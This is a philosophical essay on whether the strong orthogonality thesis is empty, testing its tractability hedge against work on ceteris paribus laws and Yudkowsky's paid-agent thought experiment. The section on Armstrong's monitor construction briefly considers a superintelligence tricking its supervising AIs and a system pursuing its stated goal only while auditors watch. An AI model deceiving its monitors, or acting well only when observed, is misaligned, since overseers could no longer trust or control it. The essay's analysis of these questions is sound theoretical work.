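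Another advantage of comparative claims is that people can test them without knowing the other factors. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 200 volunteers to decide who drinks alcohol before using a driving simulator. Poor eyesight, lack of sleep and influences nobody has thought of will then be spread evenly between the two groups, apart from chance differences. If the drinkers crash significantly more often, this supports the claim about alcohol. If a large trial finds no difference, that is strong evidence against it.

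One limit of the method is that its result applies most directly to the kind of people who took part. Another is that the treatment can change something else that affects the outcome, as when a new teaching method gets better results only because its novelty makes the teachers more enthusiastic.

### Two readings of the tractability condition

The tractability condition can be either kind of hedge, depending on how one reads the strong form:

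| Hedge | How the strong form would read | Could it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Changing what an agent wants, with the task and everything else the same, adds no difficulty | Yes |
| Exclusive and definite | Having a goal adds no difficulty, unless the goal is on a list drawn up in advance | Yes |
| Exclusive and indefinite | Having a goal adds no difficulty, unless the goal is in some way intractable | Perhaps not |

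On the comparative reading, one could imagine a trial like the one with the drivers. Researchers would take 200 AI systems of various designs and randomly assign half to be trained to want paperclips for their own sake, and the other half to want money, which they could earn by making paperclips. If the systems that wanted paperclips needed 30% more computing power to make a million of them, this would count against the strong form, at least for designs like those. Nobody would need a list of everything else that affects how well an AI makes paperclips. But the researchers would have to watch for the problem with the teaching method, because if the training that instilled the desire for paperclips was also worse in general, that alone could produce the 30% difference.

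The exclusive reading also has some support. The example of the apples, which no one can make both even and odd in number, seems to require an exclusion. Computer scientists also had a notion of tractability long before anyone wanted to defend the orthogonality thesis. And the thesis can still be refuted if the exclusion is definite. Suppose it excluded only contradictory goals, goals about substances that don't exist, and goals that require breaking a function like SHA-512. Making paperclips would not be excluded, so an unavoidable overhead for agents that want paperclips would refute the thesis.

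The trouble starts when people leave the list open and add to it whenever an agent does badly, which puts them in the same position as the runner with her sunny Tuesdays. An exclusion, unlike a comparison, also needs a cut-off, and there is no obvious point between a thousand paperclips and a galaxy of them at which the thesis should stop applying.

The comparative reading also fits the strong form's wording, "no harder than". The strong form needs a few exclusions, such as circular preferences and goals that dictate how the agent must think, but proponents can state these in advance. So the strong form, like the law of demand, is best read as a comparison with exclusions, and it risks being empty only if the exclusions are open-ended.

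Some philosophers think that even open-ended hedges are respectable. If they are right, a defender might not have to choose the comparative reading.

### Pietroski and Rey: every exception needs an explanation

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compared a hedged law to a cheque. Whoever asserts the law promises to explain every exception to it, and if they can't, the cheque was no good. Each explanation must also account for something besides the exception. Suppose demand rises but prices don't, because an earthquake has closed the market. The earthquake is a proper excuse because it also explains the cracks in the walls. A "hidden resistance to price rises" is not a proper excuse if its only sign is that prices didn't rise.

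On their account, "other things being equal, every *F* is *G*" is true and has content if three conditions hold. *F* and *G* must be the sort of properties laws can be about, each *F* that isn't *G* must have an independent explanation, and the law must cover at least one real case.

Earman and Roberts found that these conditions let in absurd laws, such as "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". A wooden ball doesn't conduct electricity, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other things about the ball, such as how it behaves when heated. There is a similar explanation for every other sphere that doesn't conduct, so the "law" meets the conditions, although being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. A similar law can be constructed for any property whose absence always has an independent explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia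 of Philosophy adds an example from Schurz, "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo".

The obvious repair is to require that *F* be relevant to *G*. Earman and Roberts doubt that anyone can say what "relevant" means here without relying on the idea of a law, which the account was supposed to help explain.

Requiring an excuse to explain something besides the failure it excuses helps separate legitimate appeals to the tractability condition from empty ones. If an agent fails to find an input that gives a chosen SHA-512 output, the difficulty of the problem explains its failure, and also explains why criminals who would make a fortune from finding such inputs fail. But if an agent has to spend computing power on preserving its goal of making paperclips, the excuse that paperclips are harder to make than they look fails the test. It explains nothing else, since people who make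 paperclips for a living have no such trouble.

An excuse can also pass and still leave the thesis untested. The wooden ball's molecular structure explains why it doesn't conduct electricity but leaves open whether shape matters. To find out, one would have to compare balls with blocks of the same wood. Similarly, an agent might fail at a task that no one can do, and also waste a tenth of its computing power because it wants success for its own sake. The task's difficulty would fully explain the failure and hide the waste. A defender with a good excuse for every failure would therefore still have to make a similar comparison between agents.

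### Strevens: hedges that point to a mechanism

Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, argues that a hedge can have a precise meaning even if the people who use it don't fully know what that meaning is. His account covers generalizations about the effects of a causal mechanism. For example, "Other things being equal, ravens are black" means that the natural mechanism that colours ravens makes them black when all the conditions it needs to work are in place. Biologists may know only some of those conditions.

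Suppose biologists find a population of grey ravens that seem otherwise normal, and conclude that the generalization is false. Decades later, they discover that an industrial pollutant had blocked the development of the birds' plumage. Strevens thinks they would then decide that the grey ravens had been irrelevant all along, because the hedge had excluded the pollutant's effects even before anyone knew about it.

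People can pick out a mechanism they don't understand by pointing to examples of its effects. The astronomer Henrietta Leavitt found that the brightness of certain pulsating stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud was related to how long each pulse took. She knew nothing about why they pulsated, but her hypothesis was about whatever made *those* stars pulsate, and about other stars that pulsated for the same reason.

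Such claims are not empty, because the mechanism may not do what people think it does. Biologists could have discovered that ravens are naturally grey and that the black ones had a rare disease. Strevens's more difficult example is the Phillips curve, the idea that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. A defender could say that the relationship holds as long as people's expectations of inflation stay constant, and a mechanism that works this way does exist. Strevens answers that economists had made a false claim about the mechanisms that actually drove Western economies after the war. They can't rescue it by switching to a mechanism that would have made it true.

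The main objection is that there may be no mechanism for the hedge to refer to. Victorian doctors might have said that hysteria causes insomnia, other things being equal. But the women they diagnosed with hysteria had a variety of unrelated problems, so the claim had no single mechanism to refer to. Strevens accepts that such a claim is defective, with a "gaping hole" where part of its meaning should be. His account also leaves a practical problem, because a claim can have plenty of content and still be hard to test for a long time. When the grey ravens first turned up, nobody could have known whether they refuted the generalization.

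A defender of the orthogonality thesis could say something similar about "intractable". Perhaps the word refers to a real feature of goals that people recognize in clear cases but don't yet fully understand, as people could recognize gold before they knew any chemistry. Doubtful cases, such as goals that involve very large concepts, could then already have a right answer. Under Strevens's treatment of the Phillips curve, defenders also couldn't change the meaning of "intractable" whenever it threatened the thesis.

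The clear cases may not have one feature in common, though. The goal about the apples is contradictory, phlogiston doesn't exist, and the SHA-512 goal is merely out of reach of any known method. Like the Victorian patients' complaints, these obstacles have no shared mechanism, but they would all stop anyone, whatever that person's motive. If this is what "intractable" means, a difficulty that arises only for agents with a certain terminal goal does not count as intractability, and the defender must again make a comparison.

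### Earman and Roberts: unfinished claims

Earman and Roberts think that philosophers should stop looking for the conditions under which hedged laws are true. They reached this view after constructing such conditions themselves. On their best attempt, a hedged law is true in a given science if:

- scientists can't systematically produce exceptions to it with the techniques of that science,
- it is at least approximately true in some circumstances, and
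- those circumstances hold in most of the cases to which people intend to apply it.

The laws of thermodynamics meet this standard. A closed system can, very rarely, become more ordered by chance, and physicists can use statistical mechanics to calculate how unlikely they are to see this on a large scale. So "most cases" has a clear meaning. But physicists don't usually add "other things being equal" to these laws. In psychology and economics, where people do add it, nobody can say exactly what "most" of the intended cases are.

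Earman and Roberts conclude that the phrase "ceteris paribus" marks "work in progress". Researchers have noticed that a generalization mostly holds in some vaguely defined range of circumstances, and they hope to find a similar law that is exact. Until they find it, they have made no definite claim that evidence could confirm or refute.

Scientists in these fields do test definite claims of another kind, such as the claim that, in a certain population, two things are correlated within every group whose members are alike in certain listed respects. Earman and Roberts think a study of peasant politics by Jeffery Paige comes close to this form. Paige related the political activity of cultivators between 1948 and 1970 to their economic relations with non-cultivators, controlling for such things as whether there were progressive urban parties nearby.

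Lange's earlier paper contains an objection to this approach. Scientists use hedged laws to explain events and to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. Lange would say that a philosophical theory fails to describe science as scientists practise it if it implies that these laws have no definite content. Earman and Roberts answer that a well-controlled correlation can help to explain events without being a law. This reply is reasonable for Paige's peasants. But people also want laws to guide them about very different populations, and a correlation in one population gives only limited guidance about those.

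If Earman and Roberts are right, the strong form with an open-ended tractability condition is neither true nor false, but a placeholder for a claim that nobody has yet formulated. Defining it by what happens in "most cases" would not help, because nobody has an agreed way of counting possible minds and goals like the one physicists have for the states of a gas. A definite replacement in the style of Paige's study would cover AI systems of a specified kind with the same architecture, training data and other listed factors. The claim would be that those that want a result for its own sake need no more computing power to reach it than those that produce it for pay.

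This claim could clearly be false. It is also much narrower than the orthogonality thesis, which people mostly use to think about superintelligent agents that no one has built. Lange's objection is therefore stronger here than in the case of the peasants.

### Possible designs are not markets

The comparison with hedged laws has limits, because the law of demand describes what causes what in actual markets, while the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Strevens's answer applies only to generalizations about causal mechanisms, and a claim about what is possible needs different evidence. But non-causal claims can be hedged too, and the hedge can also make them empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the moral rule that, other things being equal, you should not hurt anybody, which has exceptions such as self-defence.

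Strictly, *A*(*U*) is the cost of the *best possible* agent that has *U* as its terminal goal:

*A*(*U*) = the smallest cost(*a*), for all possible agents *a* that want *U*.

An experiment on existing agents can only give an upper limit for this number. Suppose *T*(*U*) is 100 units and the best agent anyone has built needs 130. If people have tried hard to do better, this is evidence against the strong form, but it isn't a refutation, because another design might need only 100. Building an agent that needs only 100 would settle the question for that goal, even if many other designs waste resources. By contrast, finding one market that fits the law of demand does little to establish that law.

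Even on the comparative reading, the thesis is harder to refute by experiment than an ordinary law, but it needs less hedging. A claim about actual markets has to allow for earthquakes, panics and other disruptions, whereas a claim about the best possible design doesn't have to allow for faulty parts or careless engineers, because the best design has neither. Once the few stated exclusions are in place, a defender of the thesis can explain away an apparent counterexample only by appealing to the difficulty of the goal itself.

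## Measuring how hard a goal is, independently of the agent that wants it

Appealing to a goal's difficulty is harmless if people can measure that difficulty without looking at the agent that has the goal. Yudkowsky's Arbital article gives a rule for which difficulties belong to a goal, and a thought experiment about aliens that can serve as the measure. Together they are the best reply to the charge that the strong form is true by definition.

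### Which difficulties belong to the goal

Yudkowsky's rule is that a goal's difficulty includes only the difficulty of working out which outward actions would achieve an outward result. For paperclips, this covers questions such as where to find steel, how to bend wire quickly and how to keep the factory workers fed. It doesn't cover two other questions that an agent might face:

- How can I make sure that I go on pursuing *U*?
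- What kind of successor would want to pursue *U*?

A successor is an agent that carries on another agent's work, such as an improved version that an AI builds of itself. Yudkowsky accepts that the thesis would be contradicted if these two questions turned out to be especially hard for every goal except being nice to all sapient life. He doesn't want the thesis to be true only because of how he "sneakily defined" the search problem.

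So if every capable paperclip maker had to use a tenth of its computing power to preserve its goal, a defender who accepts the rule could not reply that making paperclips is less tractable than people had thought.

The rule is less clear about successors, because building a machine is an outward action. In Yudkowsky's account, a paperclip maximizer considering whether to write new code for itself only needs to ask how many paperclips will exist if it does. That is a factual question about consequences, much like where to find steel. A defender could therefore count the difficulty of building loyal successors as part of the search for outward actions, which would make redescription possible again.

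To settle such cases, one can ask whether somebody who didn't care about paperclips would have the same trouble. A woman who makes paperclips only for the money also has to make sure the machines she builds keep working when she isn't watching, so that difficulty comes from the task of making paperclips. But she can leave the business to people who like money as much as she does. If it is easy to produce a successor that wants money and hard to produce one that wants paperclips, the extra difficulty comes from having paperclips as the goal.

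### The aliens' offer

Yudkowsky imagines aliens coming to Earth and credibly offering people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips. If the aliens offered the same reward for making the SHA-512 hash of the universe equal zero, or for making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, nobody would know how to do it.

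He then restates the strong form as the claim that an agent that wants a result for its own sake can achieve it at least as well as you, or a superintelligent version of you, could for pay. This would be false if an agent that wants paperclips could keep its goal only by never examining it, because an agent working for pay would not have that handicap.

A short calculation shows why the offer works as a measure. Let *N* be the number of paperclips, and let *m* be the value that the paid agent places on the reward for one. The paid agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward:

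E[*mN* | π] = *m* × E[*N* | π].

Since *m* is a positive constant, the policy that maximizes this also maximizes E[*N* | π], the committed agent's objective. Both agents face the same search problem, so we can find out how hard it is by studying only the agent that doesn't care about paperclips.

The calculation depends on some assumptions about the aliens:

- **The reward keeps its value.** A person with a billion dollars might not bother to earn another million. This is presumably why Yudkowsky raises the offer in another version to a galaxy's worth of resources per paperclip.
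- **The aliens pay only for real paperclips.** Otherwise the easiest policy might be to fake them.
- **The paid agent is certain of the reward.** Taylor points out that as people became more intelligent, they would change their minds about which aliens were honest and what they were likely to reward. Time spent worrying about this is a cost of working for pay. Including it would make paid work look harder than it is, and so make the thesis too easy to satisfy.
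- **The aliens don't help.** Otherwise the paid agent could ask them whether a bent staple counts as a paperclip. Both agents should start with the same description of what counts.

Researchers also need a way to tell a committed agent from a paid one. Armstrong suggests, informally, that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so an agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. While the aliens' offer stands, a well-paid paperclip maker also fits this description. If that made it a committed agent, researchers would be comparing paid agents with themselves, and the thesis could not fail. "Any circumstances" must therefore include those in which nobody pays and nobody ever will, because only a committed agent would keep making paperclips then.

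### A version that could fail

With the paid agent as the measure, the strong form becomes a claim about two costs. For every goal *U* and every score *q* such that *P*(*U*, *q*) ≤ *B*,

*A*(*U*, *q*) ≤ *P*(*U*, *q*) + *ε*.

The symbols mean the following:

- *U* is a function that scores outcomes, for example by counting paperclips.
- *q* is a score that an agent might reach, such as a million paperclips.
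- *P*(*U*, *q*) is the lowest cost at which any possible paid agent reaches *q*.
- *A*(*U*, *q*) is the lowest cost at which any possible committed agent, whose terminal goal is *U*, reaches *q*.
- *B* is the largest budget that counts as realistic. A goal is tractable, up to the score *q*, if a paid agent can reach *q* within this budget.
- *ε* is a small allowance, which is the same for every goal and which people settle before they look at any results.

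In words, if an agent could reach a score for pay using a realistic amount of resources, then some agent that wants the result for its own sake could reach the same score using at most slightly more.

*P*(*U*, *q*) replaces *T*(*U*), the difficulty of the goal, which a defender of the thesis could define as whatever the committed agent needs. *P*(*U*, *q*) has to measure what the *best* agent working for pay needs, because a committed agent could easily match a lazy or incompetent one. The inequality runs in only one direction because Yudkowsky claims that the committed agent can do "at least" as well. If the committed agent needed less because it loved the work, that would not count against his claim.

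The score matters because an extra difficulty might appear only on large projects. An agent that makes a single paperclip can finish before its goal has time to change. An agent that wants to turn a galaxy into paperclips may need thousands of generations of successors, and a small difficulty in passing on the goal could add up to a large one over that many generations.

For example, suppose the allowance is 5 units of computing power, the budget is 10,000, and each goal has one score of interest.

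| Goal | Paid agent's cost | Committed agent's cost | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a million paperclips | 100 | 103 | Agrees with the strong form, since 103 is less than 105 |
| Make a million marbles | 100 | 180 | Counts against it, since 180 is more than 105 |
| Find an input with a chosen SHA-512 output | Far above 10,000 | Far above 10,000 | Nothing, because the goal is not tractable |

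Suppose a defender says that making marbles turned out to be harder than it looked, and that the tractability of the marble goal is really 180. The inequality for marbles becomes 180 ≤ 180 + 5, which is true. The gap of 80 units has disappeared, although both agents still need what they needed before. The defender could make the same revision if the committed agent needed 9,000 units. We can tell that the goal itself is no harder than before because people who make marbles for money still need only 100.

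A defender could hide the gap in a less obvious way by using the wrong agent to decide which goals are tractable. Suppose the budget were 150, and a goal counted as tractable only if a *committed* agent could achieve it within that budget. The marbles goal would then count as intractable, like SHA-512, and the thesis would no longer cover it. *P* therefore has to appear in the tractability condition as well as in the inequality.

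To meet Pietroski and Rey's demand for an independent explanation, the claim "this goal is hard" has to fit how hard the goal is for agents that don't want it.

However, because *P* is the cost of the best possible paid agent, researchers can only find upper limits for it, as with *A*. If someone invented a way to make a million paperclips for pay at a cost of 60, the committed agent's cost of 103 would no longer be consistent with the thesis, unless that agent could use the invention too. Apparent successes are therefore provisional, as apparent failures already were. A proof that some extra cost is unavoidable would avoid this problem, but a comparison of real systems would not.

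### How large an allowance

Nobody has fixed *ε*, and its value affects which agents pass. At Yudkowsky's suggested 95% efficiency, a committed agent could use about 105 units on a job that takes a paid agent 100, so the paperclip maker in the example passes and the marble maker fails. If 50% efficiency were enough, the limit would be 200 units and both would pass.

Unlike a percentage, an allowance of a fixed number of units is also stricter for larger jobs. Suppose wanting paperclips always adds 3% to the resources a job takes. A job of 100 units then takes 3 extra units, which is within an allowance of 5 units. A job of 5,000 units takes 150 extra, which is far over 5 units but within an allowance of 5%. A fixed allowance therefore requires the committed agent's efficiency to approach 100% as jobs get larger. This is close to the standard Christiano assumed in his exchange with Yudkowsky,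 so a defender who prefers Yudkowsky's standard should state the allowance as a percentage.

Christiano (2015) used a simple model to estimate how much a 5% loss of productivity would matter. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of about two, so a project with a 5% handicap wins about 48% of the time instead of 50%. Allowing for his other views about the future, he guessed that the real loss might be a few tenths of a percent, which he called "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He also noted that the handicap matters more if there are more competitors, or if luck averages out over a long race.

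The same model gives a project with half its rival's productivity roughly a 24% chance of winning, and a project with a tenth of its rival's productivity about a 1% chance. So someone asking whether a nice AI could compete with less scrupulous rivals can accept an allowance of 5%, but should be wary of one of 50%.

Christiano still preferred the stricter standard for practical work. He thought it was easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. He also thought the thesis was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. That is a good reason to insist on the same allowance for all goals, because a larger one for complicated or humane goals would make the thesis weakest where people most want to rely on it.

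Armstrong describes a construction that suggests where an allowance might come from. If someone holds a gun to your head, you will work hard at almost anything they demand, and the gun doesn't make you less intelligent. Armstrong proposes putting both parties into one AI. Most of it is a capable agent that values its own survival most. The rest is a simple monitor that measures progress towards *U* and punishes or erases the capable part if there isn't any. In a gentler version, the two parts are like a company and an employee, with an internal reward signal as wages.

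If the combined system counts as an agent with the goal *U*, then

*A*(*U*, *q*) ≤ *P*(*U*, *q*) + the cost of the monitor.

This has the same form as the testable version, with the resources the monitor needs in place of *ε*. A monitor for paperclips would need few resources, because a simple device can count paperclips. But for a goal like human happiness, the monitor might have to be nearly as sophisticated as the agent it watches. Armstrong uses the construction only for human-level AIs and goals that are easy to measure. In a related argument, he has a committee of human-level AIs supervise a superintelligence, and he concedes that this fails if the superintelligence is good enough at tricking them. The aliens' offer avoids this problem because the thought experiment rules out cheating, which a real monitor would have to prevent.

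It is also debatable whether the combined system wants *U*. A company in which everybody works for the money may pursue its official mission only while auditors are checking. Armstrong thinks a human-like employee would soon adopt the company's goals as its own, much as some hostages come to sympathize with their captors. That may be true of people, but it is a guess that other kinds of minds would do the same.

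### Costs that every agent shares

A paid agent also has a terminal goal, even if it is only to be rich. Suppose that working out how to make a million paperclips takes 90 units, and that keeping any terminal goal stable takes another 10. The paid agent uses the 10 units to preserve its love of money, and the committed agent uses them to preserve its love of paperclips. Both need 100 units, so comparing them doesn't measure the 10 units needed to have a terminal goal at all.

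Whether this matters depends on which of Yudkowsky's sentences one takes as the thesis. He writes that the agent's thinking involves no difficulty beyond what is inherent in the question of which policies score highly on *U*. By that standard, the 10 units are a counterexample. But his restatement about the aliens only compares agents with each other, so it remains true if they all carry the same burden. The comparison also seems closer to the idea of orthogonality, because if every terminal goal is equally hard to maintain, we still can't infer an agent's goal from its intelligence.

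Some costs that seem to apply to every agent would still show up if *P* is the minimum over every kind of agent that can work for pay. Such an agent doesn't need a *stable* goal. It could want fame one year and beautiful gardens the next, and still find the aliens' reward useful throughout. If keeping a goal fixed adds to the cost, this drifting agent would make paperclips at a lower cost than an agent that always wants money or one that always wants paperclips. The paid cost would then fall to 90, and the extra 10 units would become visible.

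This also means researchers shouldn't use humans as the standard paid agents, although Yudkowsky's story makes that choice seem natural. People get bored, fall ill and quarrel with their colleagues, all of which makes their paid work more expensive, so a paperclip maximizer could have serious defects and still outperform them.

Another possible baseline is an agent that only answers questions. Armstrong discusses "Oracles", superintelligent AIs that accurately predict the consequences of policies. He argues that if someone could build one, they could attach it to a human-level AI with any goal, which would query the Oracle about its options and choose the best. The resources the Oracle needs to answer would then measure how hard the search is, without including any overhead from wanting money. However, an Oracle may still need something like the goal of answering accurately, so this baseline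 wouldn't necessarily remove all shared overhead.

### Goals about the agent's own thinking

Yudkowsky admits that the thesis is "not literally, absolutely universal". He exempts goals that require an agent to think in a particular way as well as achieve a result, such as making paperclips for some reason other than valuing them.

Such an exemption is a second hedge, on top of the tractability condition, and it would be suspicious if it served only to remove awkward cases. The aliens' offer gives a better reason for it, because payment can buy an outward result but not a motive. If aliens offered to pay you to make paperclips for no reward, you could not honestly collect the money. We therefore can't compare the difficulty of such a goal for a paid agent with its difficulty for a committed one, so the inequality doesn't apply.

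A LessWrong commenter gave a more puzzling example: fill the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is a prime number. This goal can be stated in a few words, and half of it is an ordinary result in the outside world. But an agent that sincerely believed 4 was prime might make engineering mistakes, and working around the false belief could take a lot of extra work. The exemption covers the belief, but the thesis still applies to the paperclip half of the goal.

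According to the Arbital article's revision history, an earlier version exempted goals that "refer to themselves or to decision algorithms" from the thesis, while the current version exempts goals that "single out particular optimization methods". The new wording seems to exempt fewer goals. The earlier wording might have exempted "let there be many agents that want paperclips", because it refers to a kind of goal. The current wording seems to include it, because it prescribes no method, and aliens could certainly pay somebody to create such agents.

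The comparison with paid agents also makes some other exclusions unnecessary. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's intelligence even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be much less efficient. An agent paid to impress these people would have to become less efficient too, so the goal interferes with both agents.

The exemption is only for goals whose *content* includes a way of thinking. A careless defender could stretch it, as with the tractability condition, to cover the difficulty of staying loyal to paperclips, since loyalty is a matter of how an agent thinks. But an ordinary goal like making paperclips doesn't mention loyalty, so Yudkowsky's rule counts the difficulty of staying loyal to it against the thesis.

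The exemption limits the claim that people could build a nice AI. Yudkowsky says the thesis covers niceness only to the extent that a person offered a billion dollars to be nice could work out what to do. That includes feeding people, curing their diseases and leaving them free to run their own lives, but not doing these things *out of affection*, which no payment can secure. The strong form therefore doesn't imply that people could build an AI that cares about them as well as treating them well.

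### Three kinds of cost

So far the examples have used computing power as the measure of what an agent requires, but the measure could also be the length of its program or the effort of designing it. An agent may require little by one measure and a huge amount by another. A program that tries every possible plan and picks the best might be only a page long, yet it could run for trillions of years without choosing a plan.

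Taylor reads the strong form in terms of program length. On her reading, the program for an agent with a certain level of intelligence and a certain goal is about as long as the program for the intelligence, plus the description of the goal, plus a constant:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant.

As an invented example, suppose the intelligence takes a million bits to describe and the goal of making paperclips takes 5,000. If joining them takes 200 bits whatever the goal is, the whole agent takes 1,005,200. On this reading, the strong form would fail if paperclip makers needed another 50,000 bits to stop them from concluding that paperclips are pointless.

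Taylor thinks the strong form does fail, but for a different reason. A mind and a goal can share parts. If a mind already contains machinery for finding certain mathematical structures, a goal about those structures needs only a short additional description, so the whole program might take 1,001,000 bits instead of 1,005,200. She concludes that some combinations of intelligence and goals are more natural than others, which contradicts the strong form.

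Her example counts against the approximate equality but not against the one-sided version, which allows a committed agent's program to be shorter than expected as long as no committed agent's program has to be much longer. Shared parts shorten the programs for some goals without making the others longer than the sum of their parts. They may still affect which agents are likely to exist, since someone who generates programs at random will hit on short ones more often.

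Program length is also a weak test because brute-force search nearly guarantees that the thesis passes. Suppose a short program can search through all plans and accept any scoring function as input. Making it pursue a new goal only requires adding a description of that goal, so the total length can't be much more than the length of the program plus that of the description. This would be true even if every agent with that goal needed more computing power than the universe can supply. Christiano asked whether the thesis was supposed to cover "an arbitrarily dumb search" with unlimited computing power. He thought a claim about efficiency made more sense, partly because physical resources are limited and partly because forecasts of AI need such a claim.

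A committed agent's program contains the description of the goal from the start, while a paid agent can read it in the aliens' letter. If the letter didn't count towards the paid agent's length, committed agents would seem to need longer programs, by an amount that grew with the complexity of the goal, only because of where the description was stored.

For computing power, the evidence from machine learning is mixed. An agent that makes a new plan at every step can change goals easily, because its planner works with any scoring function. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that such planning takes an enormous amount of computation. AI developers therefore often train a system to produce good actions directly, without planning each time. This takes much less computation, but a system that has learned to earn one reward may do very badly if someone switches it to another.

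This shows that building a single agent that can take on any goal at short notice takes a lot of resources. The strong form doesn't require such an agent, because it allows a separate one for each goal, with its own trained habits. An agent that wants paperclips and has good habits could run on as few resources as an equally well-trained agent that is paid to make them. Training those habits is part of the effort of design, but a paid agent that was new to paperclips would need training too. Only the difference between learning to make paperclips and learning to want them would therefore count as extra design effort.

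Yudkowsky's revisions suggest that he is now thinking about running the agent. He replaced "creating" an agent with its "existence", and changed a phrase about "specifying" an agent to one about its "necessary internal cognition". Under the current wording, computing power is the natural measure of difficulty.

Armstrong has a thought experiment that is better suited to measuring design effort. Instead of paying for paperclips, a powerful and truthful being promises people great rewards if they design an efficient algorithm with a certain goal, and destruction if they fail. They have a million years and vast resources. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies his version of the thesis must expect them to fail, which he finds very hard to believe. He is probably right for most goals. But suppose they succeeded after 900,000 years, when designing an agent that could do the same job for pay took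 only twenty years. Armstrong's claim that such an algorithm can exist would still hold, but the strong form would have failed badly as a claim about design.

### When people change their minds about what is hard

Computer scientists sometimes revise their views about which problems are hard, for reasons that have nothing to do with agents. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant *c* greater than zero such that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. OpenAI's algorithm needs fewer than that once *n* is large enough, however small *c* is.

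Many results about the hardness of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support, although the problems may still be hard. A defender of the thesis who had cited one of these results to excuse an agent's failure would need a new excuse, even though nobody had learned anything new about minds or goals.

The computation needed at realistic problem sizes is a steadier guide to difficulty. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main result tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods people already use in practice. An agent that solved such problems for pay would therefore need as much computing power in November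 as it did in September, and so would an agent that solved them for their own sake. Even a practical breakthrough would not change the comparison between the two agents, as long as both could use it.

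## Which assumption to blame when a prediction fails

Suppose a laboratory spends ten years trying to build a capable agent that wants some outcome *U* for its own sake, and every attempt fails. A critic counts this as evidence against the strong form of the thesis, while a defender answers that *U* must be intractable. Comparing an agent paid to pursue *U* with one that wants it for its own sake would help settle this, but the laboratory may never have built a paid agent, leaving only its failures as evidence.

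### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that physicists never test a hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction from it, they also need auxiliary hypotheses, for example about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they learn that at least one of their assumptions is false, but not which one.

To predict from the strong form that the laboratory will succeed, someone would need at least four auxiliary hypotheses:

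- *U* is tractable.
- The systems that the laboratory built really had *U* as their terminal goal. If the training produced agents that wanted their trainers' approval instead, their poor results tell us nothing about agents that want *U*.
- The builders were competent.
- Their method of building allows that goal. A design like AIXI-tl, for example, would rule out goals about the outside world.

The failures suggest that the strong form or at least one of these four assumptions is false, though competent people with a good method can also fail through bad luck.

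Critics can blame the same assumptions. If the laboratory had announced an agent that wanted *U* and pursued it efficiently, a critic could have said that the agent only wanted approval. Either side can therefore dismiss an unfavorable result by disputing the assumption about what the system really wants.

Quine went further than Duhem. He applied the point to all our beliefs, from geography to logic, and added that we can hold any statement true, whatever happens, if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. People often attribute both ideas to Duhem, but Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, argues that Duhem would have rejected the second. Duhem was writing about sciences like physics, in which researchers need a theory to interpret what their instruments show. He claimed only that a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is wrong. A timid physicist might keep the fundamental hypotheses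 and add corrections, while a bold one might change the fundamentals. Logic allows either response if it accounts for the experiment. Duhem thought that physicists then choose between them by "good sense", which he considered rational though not deductive.

A failed prediction shows that at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't follow that scientists can keep whichever assumption they prefer by changing the others. Similarly, a detective may know that one of two witnesses is lying, but not which, and still be unable to build a convincing case for the one she prefers. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made a similar objection, that if scientists blame an auxiliary hypothesis, logic doesn't guarantee they can find a non-trivial replacement that fits what they observed. Ariew reports that Quine found this persuasive and conceded in a letter to Grünbaum that the thesis as he had used it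 was "probably trivial".

So Quine is little help to a defender of the strong form, because changing what she means by "tractable" would be the trivial kind of rescue.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781 but could not make its orbit fit Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the discrepancy. A year later astronomers found the planet, Neptune, with a telescope.

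*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) contrasts this success with a later failure of Le Verrier's. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, which he called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed. The planet did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without it.

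Popper's rule for such rescues was that scientists should accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it doesn't make their system of theories less testable, and preferably makes it more so. Neptune and Vulcan both pass, because the astronomers who proposed them said where to look, although only Neptune turned out to exist. The rule excludes rescues that nobody could check, such as a planet that no instrument could ever detect, but it doesn't separate true rescues from false ones.

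A defender of the thesis can mean two things when she blames a failed prediction on intractability. If she means that paid agents will fail at *U* too, she has made a new prediction that could turn out to be false, as astronomers did when they proposed Neptune. If she means that *U* is hard only for agents that want it, she has predicted nothing new, like someone who proposes an undetectable planet, and has described a counterexample to her own thesis.

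Blaming one of the other auxiliary hypotheses can also lead to new predictions. If the builders were incompetent, they should do badly with goals that other teams have instilled. If the method was at fault, a different method should work better. If the agents really wanted approval, they should drop *U* as soon as they can get more approval by doing something else.

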